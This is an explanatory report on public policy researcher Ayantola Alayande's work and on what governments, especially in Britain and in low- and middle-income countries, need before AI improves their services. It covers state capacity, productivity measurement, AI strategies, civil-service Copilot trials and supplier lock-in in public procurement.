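# Ayantola Alayande on government adoption of AI and digital state capacity

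## Alayande's work and the meaning of digital state capacity

Ayantola Alayande is a public policy researcher who studies how governments use digital technology and how African and other low- and middle-income countries (LMICs, those below the World Bank's high-income threshold) govern artificial intelligence. His research on the British public sector and on AI in Africa bears on what staff, records, hardware and purchasing skill a public body must already have before an AI system is of much use to it.

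Alayande was a research assistant at the University of Cambridge on the Digitalisation of the Public Sector project, which looks at digital government in the UK and elsewhere. According to an older university profile, he studied how digitalisation affects productivity in the UK's public bodies and private firms. The Bennett Institute for Public Policy, his former employer, now lists him as an alumnus on its *Ayantola Alayande* page. Before Cambridge, he worked for the Africa division of Kantar, a market research company, and for Dataphyte, a media research organisation in Nigeria.

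Alayande's AI work dates from 2023. On his University of Oxford profile, he describes himself as a former research fellow at Research ICT Africa, which studies digital policy in Africa, and a researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance. His projects include the African Union's Continental AI Strategy and the African Observatory on Responsible AI. Both are also listed on his Global Center profile. Neither profile specifies what he contributed to the strategy, so its positions are weak evidence of his own views.

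He is now a research student at Oxford, where he studies how multilateral institutions get states to cooperate on AI while the international order fragments. He also studies how low- and middle-income countries reconcile that cooperation with their wish for digital sovereignty, which includes such things as data protection, self-sufficiency in computing power and a say in technical standards. His cases are AI and data infrastructure projects in South Africa and India. The Oxford and Global Center pages are undated, and the Global Center still lists him at the Bennett Institute, which he has left. The two posts are his latest known ones, and he may have moved on by December 2026.

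### Two bodies of writing

Alayande co-wrote three pieces on British policy in 2024. The first, *Public Sector Productivity Review* (Jörden, Hampton and Alayande 2024), was written with Nina Jörden and Lucy Hampton, colleagues at the Bennett Institute, and published in March. It lists fifteen questions for the government's review of public sector productivity. Alayande and Hampton (2024) condensed the paper in a blog post of 9 April, *Redefining public sector productivity*, arguing that cost-cutting can achieve little more and that money should go into skills, culture and management as well as digital tools. In the autumn, Alayande turned to British industrial policy in *Productivity and Industrial Policy by Design* (Coyle and Alayande 2024), written with Diane Coyle, an economist and professor of public policy at Cambridge.

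Alayande is the sole author of a post on AI in LMICs, *Generative AI in low-resourced contexts* (Alayande, 2023), which the Bennett Institute published on 26 June 2023. The other pieces have long author lists. "A New Research Agenda for African Generative AI" appeared later in 2023 in volume 7 of *Nature Human Behaviour*, with Rachel Adams of Research ICT Africa as lead author. *Towards an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, August 2025) proposed, among other things, a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security. Alayande is seventh of at least eighteen authors. *Mapping the potential and limitations of using generative AI technologies*, a survey by Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, deals with social and economic problems in LMICs and has more than fifty authors, including Alayande.

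Alayande's own opinions can't be inferred from a text credited to fifty people, so the 2023 post is the main source for his views on AI. The British papers are a much richer source for his views on how public institutions work, but AI comes up in them only briefly, and the reader has to connect those views to AI.

### State capacity and its digital part

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out the policies it has chosen. Jennifer Pahlka, a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, defines it in nearly the same terms in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (2024). She has in mind laws that achieve only part of what Congress intended.

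Digital state capacity is the part of state capacity that depends on staff skills, data, computing infrastructure and the ability to buy and run technology. This report uses the term for convenience; Alayande and Hampton write of "digital readiness" instead. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* lists obstacles to government AI in similar areas: skills shortages, old computer systems, poor data governance and fragmented investment.

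A government can own all of these things and still fail to use them. Pahlka's example is the Federal Information Security Management Act, an American law that gives government software teams a list of about three hundred security controls to choose from. A team is supposed to pick the controls that suit its project and spend its effort on testing them. But a launch needs signatures from several layers of management, and hardly anyone above the team can judge whether it chose well. Compliance officers expect blame for whatever the team left out and no credit for a shorter list. So the team implements all three hundred, which adds months, sometimes years, and leaves less time for the testing that would have made the software safer.

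The American federal government has plenty of money and computers. In Pahlka's example, it lacks people with both the authority to decide and the knowledge to decide well, and buying another system would not provide them. Pahlka argues from cases and long experience with federal technology projects, so the example explains how government loses capacity but does not establish how often this happens.

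Measuring state capacity is harder than defining it. Jörden and colleagues separate efficiency (how cheaply a public body buys its inputs) from organisational productivity (how much it produces with each unit of input) and effectiveness (whether what it produces achieves the social result people wanted). State capacity is closest to effectiveness, which is the hardest of the three to observe. For example, a school's effect on its pupils' careers takes years to appear and is hard to separate from the effect of the economy.

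For about 40 percent of British public services by spending, including policing, justice and defence, official statisticians still assume that output equals input, which fixes productivity growth at zero. If a police force bought software that halved its paperwork and then cut staff hours to match, it would appear to produce less. The headline figures therefore can't show whether AI has made such a service more capable.

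### Using AI, regulating it and redesigning the service

Government adoption of AI means a public body's own use of AI in its services or administration, such as the US Postal Service's use of machines to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s. Regulation means the rules a public body sets for AI that others use. An example is the suggestion in Alayande's 2023 post that platforms which generate media should have clear procedures for establishing where content came from before newsrooms deploy those platforms. The Bennett Institute for Public Policy makes a similar division in describing its Digital State programme, where it treats states as users, developers and regulators of digital technology. Tanya Filer leads that programme, which is separate from the project that employed Alayande.

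The distinction is less clear when a government writes rules for itself. Pahlka considered how the safeguards in President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, would affect the postal machines. The order called for public consultation, studies of the effect on different groups, a way to appeal against the machine's decision and a right to opt out. It is hard to see how anyone could opt out of having a machine read an envelope. Consultation alone could take years, since federal rulemaking with public comment takes four years on average. This was a forecast, and Pahlka acknowledges that the White House budget office had already softened one of the provisions that worried her. Still, she identifies a way a state could unintentionally hold back its own use of AI.

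Much of Alayande's post is about companies that build AI and officials who regulate it. He discusses government as a user of AI in only a few places, such as when he warns that officials who pad budgets could frustrate the use of AI in budget forecasting, or when he asks for procurement guidelines. Treating every recommendation in the post as advice on government adoption would overstate how full a theory of it he offers there.

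Adoption can be shallow, moving an existing process online, or deep, redesigning the work itself. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions pays pensions and benefits to around 20 million people, and Motsi-Omoijiade, Smith and colleagues report in a review for the department that many of its services are moving online. A claimant may then fill in an online form instead of a paper one while the office works as before. Jörden and colleagues' main case, ResilienceDirect, comes close to redesign. The Cabinet Office introduced this secure platform in 2014 so that police, fire services, councils and others could share information in an emergency and work from a common picture of events.

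The paper presents ResilienceDirect as a success but gives no before-and-after measure. It names the Grenfell Tower fire and the Manchester bombing among the emergencies whose reviews found poor coordination. Both happened in 2017, three years after the platform was introduced. Responders may still have coordinated better than they would have without ResilienceDirect, so these cases don't show that it failed. They are consistent with the paper's broader claim that organisational change is the most important part of most digital transformation and that a new tool resolves little by itself.

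The same claim lies behind what economists call the productivity J-curve. When an organisation adopts a new technology, it has to spend on data, training and management before it sees any return, so measured productivity first falls. It recovers later, but only if those investments pay off. The National Health Service's national IT programme began in 2002 with a budget of around £6 billion, and the government cancelled it in 2011 after years of delay and opposition from the people it affected. While a project is at the bottom of the curve, a minister cannot easily tell whether it will recover or fail. *AI can unlock productivity in public services*, a University of Cambridge opinion piece from April 2025 that draws on Bennett Institute research but is not by Alayande, likewise says that the gains from AI depend on the public sector working differently.

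### Institutions that lose what they know

Besides skills, data and computers, Coyle and Alayande consider whether an institution keeps what it has learned. In 1988 Margaret Thatcher's government abolished the Department of Trade and Industry's "sponsorship divisions", each of which dealt with a particular industry. Coyle and Alayande write that the civil service then had less contact with business and so lost knowledge and expertise, while firms found it harder to reach government.

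Frequent changes of policy made this worse. Governments produced industrial strategies in 2009, 2012 and 2017, and each was dropped after a change of government or prime minister. The 2017 strategy included a deal for the AI sector and had an expert council to advise on it. Boris Johnson's government, from the same party, scrapped both the strategy and the council and introduced a new plan in 2021. Labour set up another council after winning the 2024 election.

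Departments also failed to coordinate. Coyle and Alayande argue that when nobody coordinates policy on skills, infrastructure and research, a neglected obstacle in one area is more likely to stop policies in the other areas from working. Their reasoning applies fairly directly to technology, since a ministry with good software but unusable records would have the same problem.

Coyle and Alayande concede that any account of what better-designed policy would have achieved is speculative, so it is unclear how much weak institutional memory harmed Britain. The industries they studied did well despite it. Between 2000 and 2020, output per hour rose by about half in pharmaceuticals and in finance, compared with 19 percent in the whole economy. But a benefits office trying out its first AI system probably cannot make up for weak institutional memory in government as an established industry can,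 because the government itself does the office's work.

The *Nature Human Behaviour* article locates capacity outside government. In Research ICT Africa's promotional announcement, *Nature publication amplifies African voices in AI*, Adams explains that the authors wanted to draw attention to the "critical capacities" of African thinkers to set and pursue their own strategies for generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content. The announcement also stresses evidence-building as a basis for AI that lasts. It celebrates the capacity of researchers and innovators in Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa. It does not discuss ministries, and a country can have excellent computer scientists whom its civil service never manages to hire or consult.

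### The Kigali roundtable and the 2023 post

That article grew out of a workshop that Research ICT Africa ran in Kigali, Rwanda, in June 2023, with funding from the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation, as a side event of the AfricAI Conference. Alayande's post draws on a roundtable that the same two organisations held at the conference, very probably the same meeting. He finds that generative AI brings distinct opportunities and risks for LMICs, which also face barriers such as poor infrastructure, scarce talent and unrepresentative data. He concludes that these countries have had similar experience with earlier digital technologies since the late 1990s, and that they should build on it through closer collaboration between governments and AI innovators, and between national and international bodies.

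The post reports a conversation, so some of its ideas come from other people. Alayande credits Adams with its classification of risks, which range from faults in the technology to social inequality and damage to democratic values, and with the call for more evidence on how generative AI affects places like Africa. Paul Plantinga made the point about international standards for AI in health, and Halifet Ayemohammed Yusuf suggested that African governments might base digital rights on the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights.

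The practical recommendations are harder to attribute. They come directly after Adams's call for evidence, in a numbered sequence, and Alayande does not make clear whether he is still reporting Adams's argument or has begun his own. The account of the barriers and the conclusion are in his own voice, so they are the safest to attribute to him, even if others in the room would have said much the same.

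## What a government needs before it can use AI

A ministry in a low- or middle-income country (LMIC) that tried to run an AI product would face most of the obstacles that Alayande lists for developers. He argues that the public service is already a complicated arrangement of people and technology before anyone adds AI. In many LMICs, it also lacks reliable electricity, internet access, data storage, cloud computing (processing power rented over the internet) or skilled staff. Institutions may work badly, and officials and the public may distrust new technology. Developers therefore have to keep reworking a product even after they have built it, which implies that a service can fail even when its AI model works.

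The post lists these shortages but doesn't explain how each one causes problems. Suppose a rural clinic receives software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. The software stops when the power fails, so staff have to maintain a paper system as well. Sub-Saharan African countries average 87 blackouts a year, compared with one in North America, according to *Delivering AI Impact* (2026), a policy paper from the Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments. If the model runs in a distant data centre, a lost connection also stops the software. Without storage for old scans, nobody can check how often the software made mistakes. The health ministry also has to buy and maintain its own servers if it doesn't have cloud computing.

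The human shortages are just as damaging. A clinic with no technical staff can't connect the software to its patient records, and may not notice when an update makes the readings worse. Nurses who distrust the software will ignore it. And if nobody has the authority to refer a patient for treatment, a correct reading won't get the patient treated. Any one of these gaps can spoil the service, so a government might fix several and still see no improvement.

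Alayande's figures on skills are out of date. In 2019 almost 60 percent of top-tier AI researchers lived in the US, and about 10 percent each in China and Europe. India had roughly 386 of the world's 22,000 AI scientists with doctorates. The closest current figures, from the Tony Blair Institute, are about companies and servers instead of people. More than 90 percent of the most advanced AI models come from American and Chinese companies, and about 60 percent of servers are in Europe and North America, which have around 17 percent of the world's population. But a ministry needs few top-tier researchers. It mostly needs people who can clean up records, run a system and tell whether it is working, and neither set of figures is much help in estimating how many such people a country has.

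### Why officials might resist a good forecast

The post warns in a single sentence that corrupt officials who pad budgets could frustrate an AI forecast, but it does not explain how.

Suppose a roads office needs 80 million a year and asks for 100 million. A forecasting model trained on past requests will predict 100 million, and the padding will look like a neutral calculation. A model trained on past spending will predict the same amount if the office spent or stole everything it received. To find the true figure, analysts need to know how much road the office repaired and at what price. But the people who hold those records would lose the surplus, and they can send the records late, leave parts out or insist that next year is exceptional.

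A more accurate model gives these officials more reason to obstruct it. Software can catch some false entries, for instance by comparing prices across districts, but a person still has to act on the warning and cut the budget, and won't if they share in the proceeds. Independent audits, a real chance of punishment, or a rule letting offices keep part of what they save would change the officials' incentives. The government could make these reforms without AI.

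The post gives no case in which padding made an AI forecast wrong, so the example is only an argument. But spending data can also mislead a forecast without corruption. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025), a survey of the British public sector, found that funding rules encouraged inefficient purchases at the end of the financial year. A model trained on that spending would count those purchases as need.

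### Asking the public and winning over staff

Two of the post's recommendations, which may be Adams's rather than Alayande's, apply before wider deployment. The first is to assess the social effects of the generative AI already in use. Policymakers and developers would also ask the public where and how far it should spread, so that government priorities overlap with what users want. The second is to win the support of the people affected in each sector, especially the public sector.

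Surveys alone would be a weak basis for the first step. According to the Tony Blair Institute, 78 percent of people in Indonesia and 73 percent in Mexico think AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 37 percent in the US. The institute warns that optimism tends to be higher where people know less about AI. People whose welfare claims have been processed by an AI system might answer differently, which is a good reason to study existing uses and public opinion together.

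On the second step, the FDA (2026), a trade union for British civil servants, argues that workers are more likely to adopt new ways of working if employers involve them at the right times. A union has an interest in saying so, but its survey of more than 2,000 civil service managers suggests that consultation is rare. Only 29 percent had been consulted about AI at work, according to Bowie (2026) in *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* One official recalled that the first message from senior staff was not to use AI, and that nobody clearly explained when the message changed.

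Assist, a drafting tool for government press and publicity staff, had a better start. Its developers worked in the same service as its users, built it for that service's tasks and made training compulsory. By May 2025, 70 percent of eligible staff had adopted it, according to *Whitehall Monitor 2026*, an annual assessment by the Institute for Government, a British think tank (Keenan, Dunlop and colleagues, 2026). The tool also suited the job, so involving users doesn't fully explain its adoption.

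Consultation helps with staff who are worried or confused. It would do little about the officials who pad budgets, since they may already understand what the forecasting tool is for.

### Earlier technology and national strategies

Alayande advises developing countries to draw on their experience of digital technology since the late 1990s, but he names no project or specific lesson. One such lesson comes from Britain, where, the Institute for Government observes, citizens got used to dealing with the state online while the civil service kept working as before, so successive digital strategies fell short. A ministry planning an AI system could learn from that without knowing anything about AI.

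Generative AI also brings newer problems. Heloise Dunlop, a researcher at the institute, told Bowie that its outputs are harder to trace and reproduce than those of older algorithms. This makes it harder for ministers to explain how the state reached a decision. Experience with databases and online forms helps less with this.

Alayande also notes that many developing countries have no government unit overseeing AI, and that only four of Africa's 54 countries had a finalised national AI strategy as of 2022. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* likewise lists four "early movers" by that year: Mauritius, Egypt, Rwanda and Tunisia. AlgeriaTech, citing a report from the payments company Yellow Card, says the number had risen to 16 by April 2026.

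Other totals differ because they cover different dates or documents. The Global Center on AI Governance's undated article *African countries are racing to create AI strategies* counts at least eight adopted strategies and five in preparation. The Point's *Understanding Africa's AI governance landscape* cites a Carnegie Endowment count of 15 national documents, three of which are policies rather than strategies. These totals go out of date quickly. For example, Zimbabwe was still drafting its strategy in October 2025 and launched it the following March, as CoinGeek's *Zimbabwe launches AI strategy, Mozambique unveils digital agency* reported.

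An AI strategy is weak evidence of a government's capacity to use AI. In *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025*, Shehu and Onunwa (2025) assessed twenty countries and found that more than half had published or drafted a strategy, but only a fraction had attached budgets, laws or monitoring to it. Ethiopia is one of the few that committed money, and its July 2025 budget gave the national AI institute about $7.7 million, 42 percent more than the year before. Egypt tied with Ethiopia for the top score on the report's index, 20 out of 24, although its strategy has no clear budget lines. The index mostly measures how seriously a government has planned, so a country could score well before its citizens noticed any improvement in services.

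### A rich country with similar problems

Britain has reliable electricity and plenty of computers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology put public sector digital spending at over £26 billion in 2023 and counted about 97,000 digital and data staff, including contractors. Yet 47 percent of central government services had no digital route, which suggests that equipment is not the main obstacle. Some of the other services were only partly digital. People can apply online for Pension Credit, a benefit for poorer pensioners, but caseworkers then have to retype the details into several old systems.

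The review traces this performance to five root causes:

- Leadership: senior managers gain little in pay or promotion from making services digital or reliable.
- Structure: public bodies are independent and mostly build their own systems. NHS England alone has around 50 platforms for managing contacts with the public.
- Measurement: nobody consistently tracks digital performance. About 15 percent of those surveyed couldn't even estimate how much of their technology was obsolete.
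- Talent: pay and careers compare badly with private firms, and half of digital recruitment campaigns failed in 2024, up from 22 percent in 2019.
- Funding: money goes to new programmes ahead of upkeep. Half of respondents said that funds for replacing old systems frequently went elsewhere.

These causes have much more to do with the institutions and skills on Alayande's list than with power and internet access. A country may therefore solve its infrastructure problems and still struggle to use technology well. Money is also part of the explanation, since the review found that Britain's public sector spent around 30 percent less on technology than comparable organisations. Much of the evidence comes from a survey of over 500 leaders at 120 public bodies, who may be more willing to blame funding rules than their own decisions.

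Bowie recounts a pilot described by Anthony Finkelstein, a former government chief scientific adviser for national security. The AI tool performed well in testing, but putting it into live use meant changing several connected systems. Nobody could say with confidence what those changes would break, how long they would take or who was responsible for the risk. Alayande's problem of a working model without a working service therefore also occurs in a country without blackouts.

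Progress since the review has been uneven. Keenan and colleagues found that digital specialists made up 5.3 percent of the civil service in 2025, short of a 6 percent target. Seven core departments had a digital leader on their executive committee by December of that year, up from four in the review. Trendall (2026) reports in *Six months on, how is the digital roadmap progressing?* that by July 2026 the government was piloting new funding models and a common way to measure digital performance. It was still piloting its new approach to obsolete systems and had not yet published its digital workforce strategy.

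### What AI has done for the civil service so far

The January 2025 review found measurable benefits in only 8 percent of AI projects and cost forecasts in only 16 percent. The sponsors of the 92 percent without measurable benefits could not show the Treasury what their projects had achieved, though those projects did not necessarily fail.

The UK government announced in 2025 that staff testing Microsoft's Copilot assistant had saved an average of 26 minutes a day, by their own estimates. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) is a stronger study because it compared 1,716 users with 2,535 colleagues who had no licence. After adjusting for job, grade and enthusiasm for AI, the evaluators estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. However, the users were volunteers or nominees, all in central offices, and both groups reported their own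 times.

Self-reported time savings are weak evidence. In a trial of AI coding assistants, government developers reported saving 56 minutes a day, but the evaluators warned that respondents may have been too optimistic, according to Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*. Keenan and colleagues cite an outside study in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI while believing they were faster.

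Saving time may also not improve a service. *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025) describes a trial in which the Department for Business and Trade gave 1,000 staff Copilot for three months. According to Keenan and colleagues, the department found no robust evidence that the time savings led to higher productivity. These Copilot trials began in late 2024, and newer models would probably save more time, but a manager would still have to find a use for it.

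AI seems to save less time across the civil service than it did in the trials. The Work and Pensions volunteers saved 19 minutes a day, or about an hour and a half a week. Civil Service World's *People Survey 2025* (2026) reports that only 27 percent of civil servants surveyed in autumn 2025 said AI saved them at least an hour a week. Dunlop points out that departments with many frontline workers report the smallest savings. A job centre work coach with back-to-back appointments, for example, has few tasks to hand over to AI.

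Some tools have done well despite these problems. Probation officers used Justice Transcribe, which writes up their meetings, more than 150,000 times between October 2025 and February 2026. Bowie puts the time saved at over 25,000 hours, or about ten minutes a meeting. Writing up a meeting probably depends less on old databases than deciding a benefits claim does. A government with poor foundations can therefore use some AI well, and Alayande's argument is strongest for systems that depend on many records or offices.

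### The case for leapfrogging

The Tony Blair Institute sees an advantage in starting late. In the foreword to its paper, S. Krishnan, the top official at India's IT ministry, argues that LMICs have fewer old systems to dismantle and can therefore "leapfrog", skipping a stage that richer countries went through. The institute likewise argues that governments can design their data systems, purchasing and services around AI from the start, and build state capacity as they do so. Its models are Germany and Japan, which industrialised late but caught up by adopting proven technologies and reorganising the state to use them.

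Britain's troubles give this some support. The 2025 review found that maintaining old systems often costs three to four times as much as maintaining modern ones, and that bodies such as NHS England spend as much as 70 to 85 percent of their technology budgets on upkeep. A country without old systems could spend that money elsewhere.

The institute also describes a pilot in the Philippines in which AI added to what the state could do. Software that finds landslides in satellite images raised the mapped share of the country from 0.3 to 19 percent and cut the analysis from a week to two hours. The institute was a partner in the project, so it is reporting on its own work. The maps can save lives only if officials act on them.

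The International Growth Centre (IGC), a research organisation, describes a more modest case in *From promise to practice*. With Zambia's national statistics agency, it tested GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on turning survey answers into job and industry codes, which staff do using 300-page manuals. The model did better than human coders on industries and broad occupations, and could save about 130 workdays a year if the agency built it into its routine. Here AI could make up for scarce staff, which fits the leapfrogging argument. But the agency already had experts who could check the model's answers, and the saving depends on a change in routine that the test did not include. The IGC concludes that AI can improve capable systems but will not fix broken ones.

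The Tony Blair Institute also accepts that AI works only where governments have the institutions and digital systems to use it, and it calls weak coordination at the centre of government the most persistent barrier in low- and middle-income countries. India, its main success story, built shared systems for identity, payments and records first and is now adding AI to them. This example supports Alayande's case for building foundations first as much as it supports leapfrogging. Alayande and the Institute still disagree about whether having few old systems is much of an advantage, and whether AI can help build the missing foundations or can be used only once they exist.

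Britain has both stronger foundations and more old technology than a poor country, so comparing the two can't settle this. A better test would introduce the same tool in offices with similar electricity, staff and records but different amounts of old software. If the leapfrogging argument is right, the offices with less old software should improve more. A second test would hold the software constant and vary the staff and records, which should matter a great deal if Alayande is right. Researchers would have to choose at random which offices get the tool first, then measure the quality of the service itself, such as how long people wait and how many payments are wrong.

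To find out whether AI builds capacity, they would also have to return a few years later. In Zambia, they could check whether the statistics agency had saved its 130 workdays, and whether it could now take on a harder project without outside help.

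## Buying AI and depending on its suppliers

A ministry with few AI specialists will usually buy an AI system from an outside supplier. Alayande's 2023 post has one sentence on how to do this, among the recommendations that may be Adams's: more technology is not always the solution, and clear guidelines for procurement (choosing, contracting with and paying suppliers) could help show where the public sector does not need AI.

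The post sets out no guidelines. A simple one would require officials to describe the problem and the cheapest solution without AI before they speak to a supplier. If a licensing office is slow because every application needs four signatures, software that reads the forms faster will hardly help, and dropping two signatures costs almost nothing. *Is your government ready to buy AI?* (2026), a guide from the Open Contracting Partnership, which advises governments on public purchasing, lists a strategy for the whole organisation first among its five priorities.

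Alayande discusses dependence on suppliers mainly as a problem for developers. Developers in LMICs often build on models from the US, China and Europe. The training data may not suit local conditions, and access to closed models is very expensive. A ministry that buys the finished product takes on both problems. For example, a farm advice service might recommend a fertiliser that no local shop sells, and the ministry would pay for the foreign model through the developer's price. Users abroad can also depend on developers in LMICs. Alayande mentions minohealth AI Labs, whose tool for reading medical scans was developed in Ghana and has users in the Philippines and China.

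He makes a fuller argument about outsourcing in his British papers. Alayande and Hampton warn that outsourcing more IT might stop the public sector from developing its own capacity and make it slower to adapt. Jörden and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which public bodies lose expertise through outsourcing, become less informed customers, and then depend on suppliers even more.

Their evidence for this is thin. They report that contracting out accounted for about 32 percent of British public spending in 2017, but that figure covers every kind of service. Their main case is Carillion, which collapsed in 2018. It was mostly a construction and facilities company, so its failure is better evidence of the danger of relying on one firm than of what IT outsourcing does to staff skills. They also don't settle how long the savings from outsourcing last. Neither paper applies the argument to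 AI suppliers, though it easily extends to them.

### How a buyer gets locked in

Vendor lock-in is a buyer's dependence on a supplier that would be costly to replace, and it can develop unintentionally. If a supplier stores a ministry's records in its own format, a new supplier would have to convert and check them. Staff who have learned one product would need retraining. The officials who understood the old process may retire, so that only the supplier knows how the system works. The contract may also add exit fees or a long minimum term. A writer with 22 years in the outsourcing industry argues in *Does technology outsourcing still have a role in the public sector?* (2020) that large partnerships also tie public bodies to fixed costs and outdated ways of working.

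The Police National Computer, which British police have used since 1974, is an example of lost knowledge. One large company supported it for many years. When the Home Office looked for other bidders, none came forward, and the company won a new £48 million contract in 2022. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, describes the case in *Government’s approach to technology suppliers* (2025). It found that old systems often become "black boxes" that no rival wants to take over.

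AI can make a government more dependent on its suppliers, because staff adjust their instructions and checks to how one model behaves, and a replacement may make different mistakes. A drafting assistant is fairly easy to replace, but replacing a model that sorts benefit claims would mean testing the whole process again.

Lock-in lets a supplier charge more than a rival would, as an invented example shows. Suppose a rival would run a benefits office's AI system for 80 a year, and switching would cost 70 once. Over three years, moving to the rival would cost 3 × 80 + 70 = 310, or about 103 a year. The present supplier can therefore charge up to about 103 a year before the office would save money by leaving. If switching cost only 35, the total would be 275 and the limit about 92 a year.

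The limit is the rival's yearly price plus the switching cost divided by the number of years the buyer plans for. In the first case, an office that plans one year ahead would accept a price of up to 150, while one that plans ten years ahead would leave at anything above 87. Short budget cycles therefore make a government easier to overcharge. The example assumes that the rival is just as good and that the switch goes smoothly. Officials who fear a failed switch may tolerate an even higher price.

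A buyer has the most power before it signs, while several companies still want the contract. That is the time to agree how the supplier will hand back the data, in what format and at what price. Margetts and Dunleavy (2024) write in *The political economy of digital government* that relations between governments and technology companies shape investments that last for years or decades, so a mistake at this stage can be expensive.

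### What the auditors found

The National Audit Office estimated that central and devolved governments in the UK spend at least £14 billion a year on digital technology and programmes. It looked at five large programmes whose costs had risen by a total of £3.3 billion, or 26 percent, and whose delays added up to 29 years. The way departments dealt with suppliers contributed to the problems in all five, but it was not the only cause. Universal Credit, a benefits reform, accounted for £912 million of the increase, and inflation was one of the main reasons. The auditors drew on programmes they had already investigated, which may have gone worse than most.

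According to the auditors, purchasing staff make most of the decisions about these purchases, often without advice from digital specialists. Some specialists hear about a project only after the department has signed the contract. When specialists ask for features that would keep a system secure and easy to maintain, purchasing staff sometimes remove those features and count this as a saving. Departments then put much less effort into managing the contract than into awarding it. Of about 6,000 people in the government's commercial network, 15 manage relations with the government's 19 largest digital suppliers.

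This fits Jörden and colleagues' claim that public bodies have become poorly informed customers, but it does not show that outsourcing is the reason. Low pay and failed recruitment could have produced the same skills shortage, and the auditors did not try to separate these causes.

### Breaking up the large contracts

Britain has already tried to reduce its dependence on a few suppliers. In 2011 the government adopted a presumption against IT contracts worth more than £100 million, split up large contracts as they expired and promoted open standards. It also created online marketplaces that smaller firms could use. In 2023/24, small and medium-sized firms won 44 percent of spending through one of them, G-Cloud, according to *A Decade After Breaking Up Big IT, UK Government Confronts New Digital Dependencies* (Horton, 2025).

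Departments now had to combine the work of many suppliers, which the large contractors had previously done for them. Chad Bond, a director at the software supplier Zaizi, told Horton that the government never built up the technical and commercial staff this required. He added that it had replaced dependence on contractors with dependence on cloud companies. Zaizi is one of the smaller firms that gained from the reforms, and Bond wants more of them. But the National Audit Office also found that departments mostly lack the specialists to combine smaller contracts into one service.

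Electronic tagging of offenders shows the difficulty. In 2014 the prison and probation service divided the tags, the monitoring centre, the maps and the communications network among four suppliers, and coordinated them itself. An external review found that the service stepped in too late when the suppliers' parts did not fit together. The service also had three formal disputes with one supplier. The programme closed in 2022 without delivering the promised improvements.

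The reforms did bring some benefits. Many large departments have more in-house skill than they had in 2011, according to IT Revolution, a publisher of books on technology management. Bond also cites the National Crime Agency, which replaced large consulting firms with small specialists and cut development cycles from 8–16 months to 2–3 weeks. He concedes that using small specialists works only when a department has the skills to manage them.

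Some measures against lock-in also had drawbacks. From 2016 to 2021, spending rules favoured short contracts so that departments would not become tied to one supplier, but digital leaders told the auditors that contracts were often too short to finish large changes.

Nearly every British public body relies on American cloud companies, according to *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk* (Stan, 2026). The National Audit Office cites research by the competition regulator in which customers compared changing cloud provider to moving house or moving a business abroad. Using several providers at once reduces this dependence, but it costs more and requires staff who know each system.

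In June 2026 a House of Commons committee called for a strategy to end supplier lock-in across the public sector. Its most prominent target was Palantir, an American data company with a seven-year contract for an NHS data platform, reportedly worth £330 million. Local Government Lawyer's *Vendor lock-in on public sector data is an "unacceptable point of weakness"* (2026) reports that the committee wanted the government to use a break clause in 2027 and then either build a replacement or find a British supplier. Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip* reports that the committee also asked for a fully costed exit plan by the end of 2026. The recommendations are not binding. BNN Bloomberg's *UK reviewing Palantir’s NHS contract amid pressure to use break clause* (2026) reported that the government was reviewing the contract that month.

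A British supplier would ease worries about foreign control, which are close to the digital sovereignty issues Alayande now studies. But it could lock in the NHS just as firmly. Bill McCluggage, a former government IT director, argues in *Forget Palantir, Microsoft is the government’s real tech problem* that the larger dependence is on the software every civil servant uses. If he is right, ending one controversial contract would do little to reduce overall lock-in.

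### The case for outside suppliers

Suppliers have skills that a government cannot quickly hire. The National Audit Office, despite its criticisms, calls them an important source of expertise in large and complex systems and of help when a critical system fails. British departments struggle to recruit people with these skills, and a small ministry in a poor country would probably struggle more.

Outsourced IT has also had successes. After Carillion's collapse, the Institute for Government reviewed outsourcing in 11 areas of the public sector and judged IT a relative success, with some cost reductions, according to ITPro's *Public sector IT outsourcing labelled a success despite repeated failures*. The review, which drew on more than 50 interviews, found that senior politicians had overstated the savings but that bringing every service back in-house by default would be a mistake, according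 to Holyrood's *Outsourced IT typically more efficient, finds Institute for Government*.

Greater control by a department does not guarantee success either. The Home Office's programme to replace the Police National Computer ran five years late, and its expected cost rose from £671 million to £1,128 million. The department had changed fundamental parts of the design during the work, and its own difficulties kept it dependent on the old supplier for longer.

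New Zealand outsourced a school payroll system, which failed very publicly, and an electronic system for immigration applications, which succeeded. *Lessons for effective government IT outsourcing* uses the two cases to argue that managing contracts has to become a core government skill. Two projects cannot prove this, but they show that outsourcing alone does not determine whether a project succeeds.

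*As government outsources more IT, highly skilled in-house technologists are more essential* takes the most convincing position, that governments should keep using suppliers but employ enough technologists to choose and supervise them. This also keeps the useful part of Alayande's argument, because these staff would make a ministry a better-informed customer.

Open-weight models have given buyers another choice since 2023. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run them. Meta released Llama 2 on these terms in July 2023, a few weeks after Alayande's post, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have since released strong open-weight models. These releases make the cost problem Alayande described less common, but they don't contradict him, because he limited his point to models that are not open.

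A ministry can move an open-weight model from one hosting company to another, and the developer cannot withdraw a copy that the ministry already has. The ministry still has to pay for computers and for people to run them. If it gets both from one cloud company, it may come to depend on that company instead of the model's developer. The training data may also be as unsuitable as a closed model's. The ministry can train the model further on local records if it has good ones.

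### Buying together

Public bodies that buy together can get a better price and choose systems that work with one another. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Sarah Munby, then the top official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gave MPs the example of office software. If every department uses compatible software, their staff can work together more easily. For small countries, the greatest benefit may be shared expertise, since ten ministries could pay for one good team of testers that none could afford alone.

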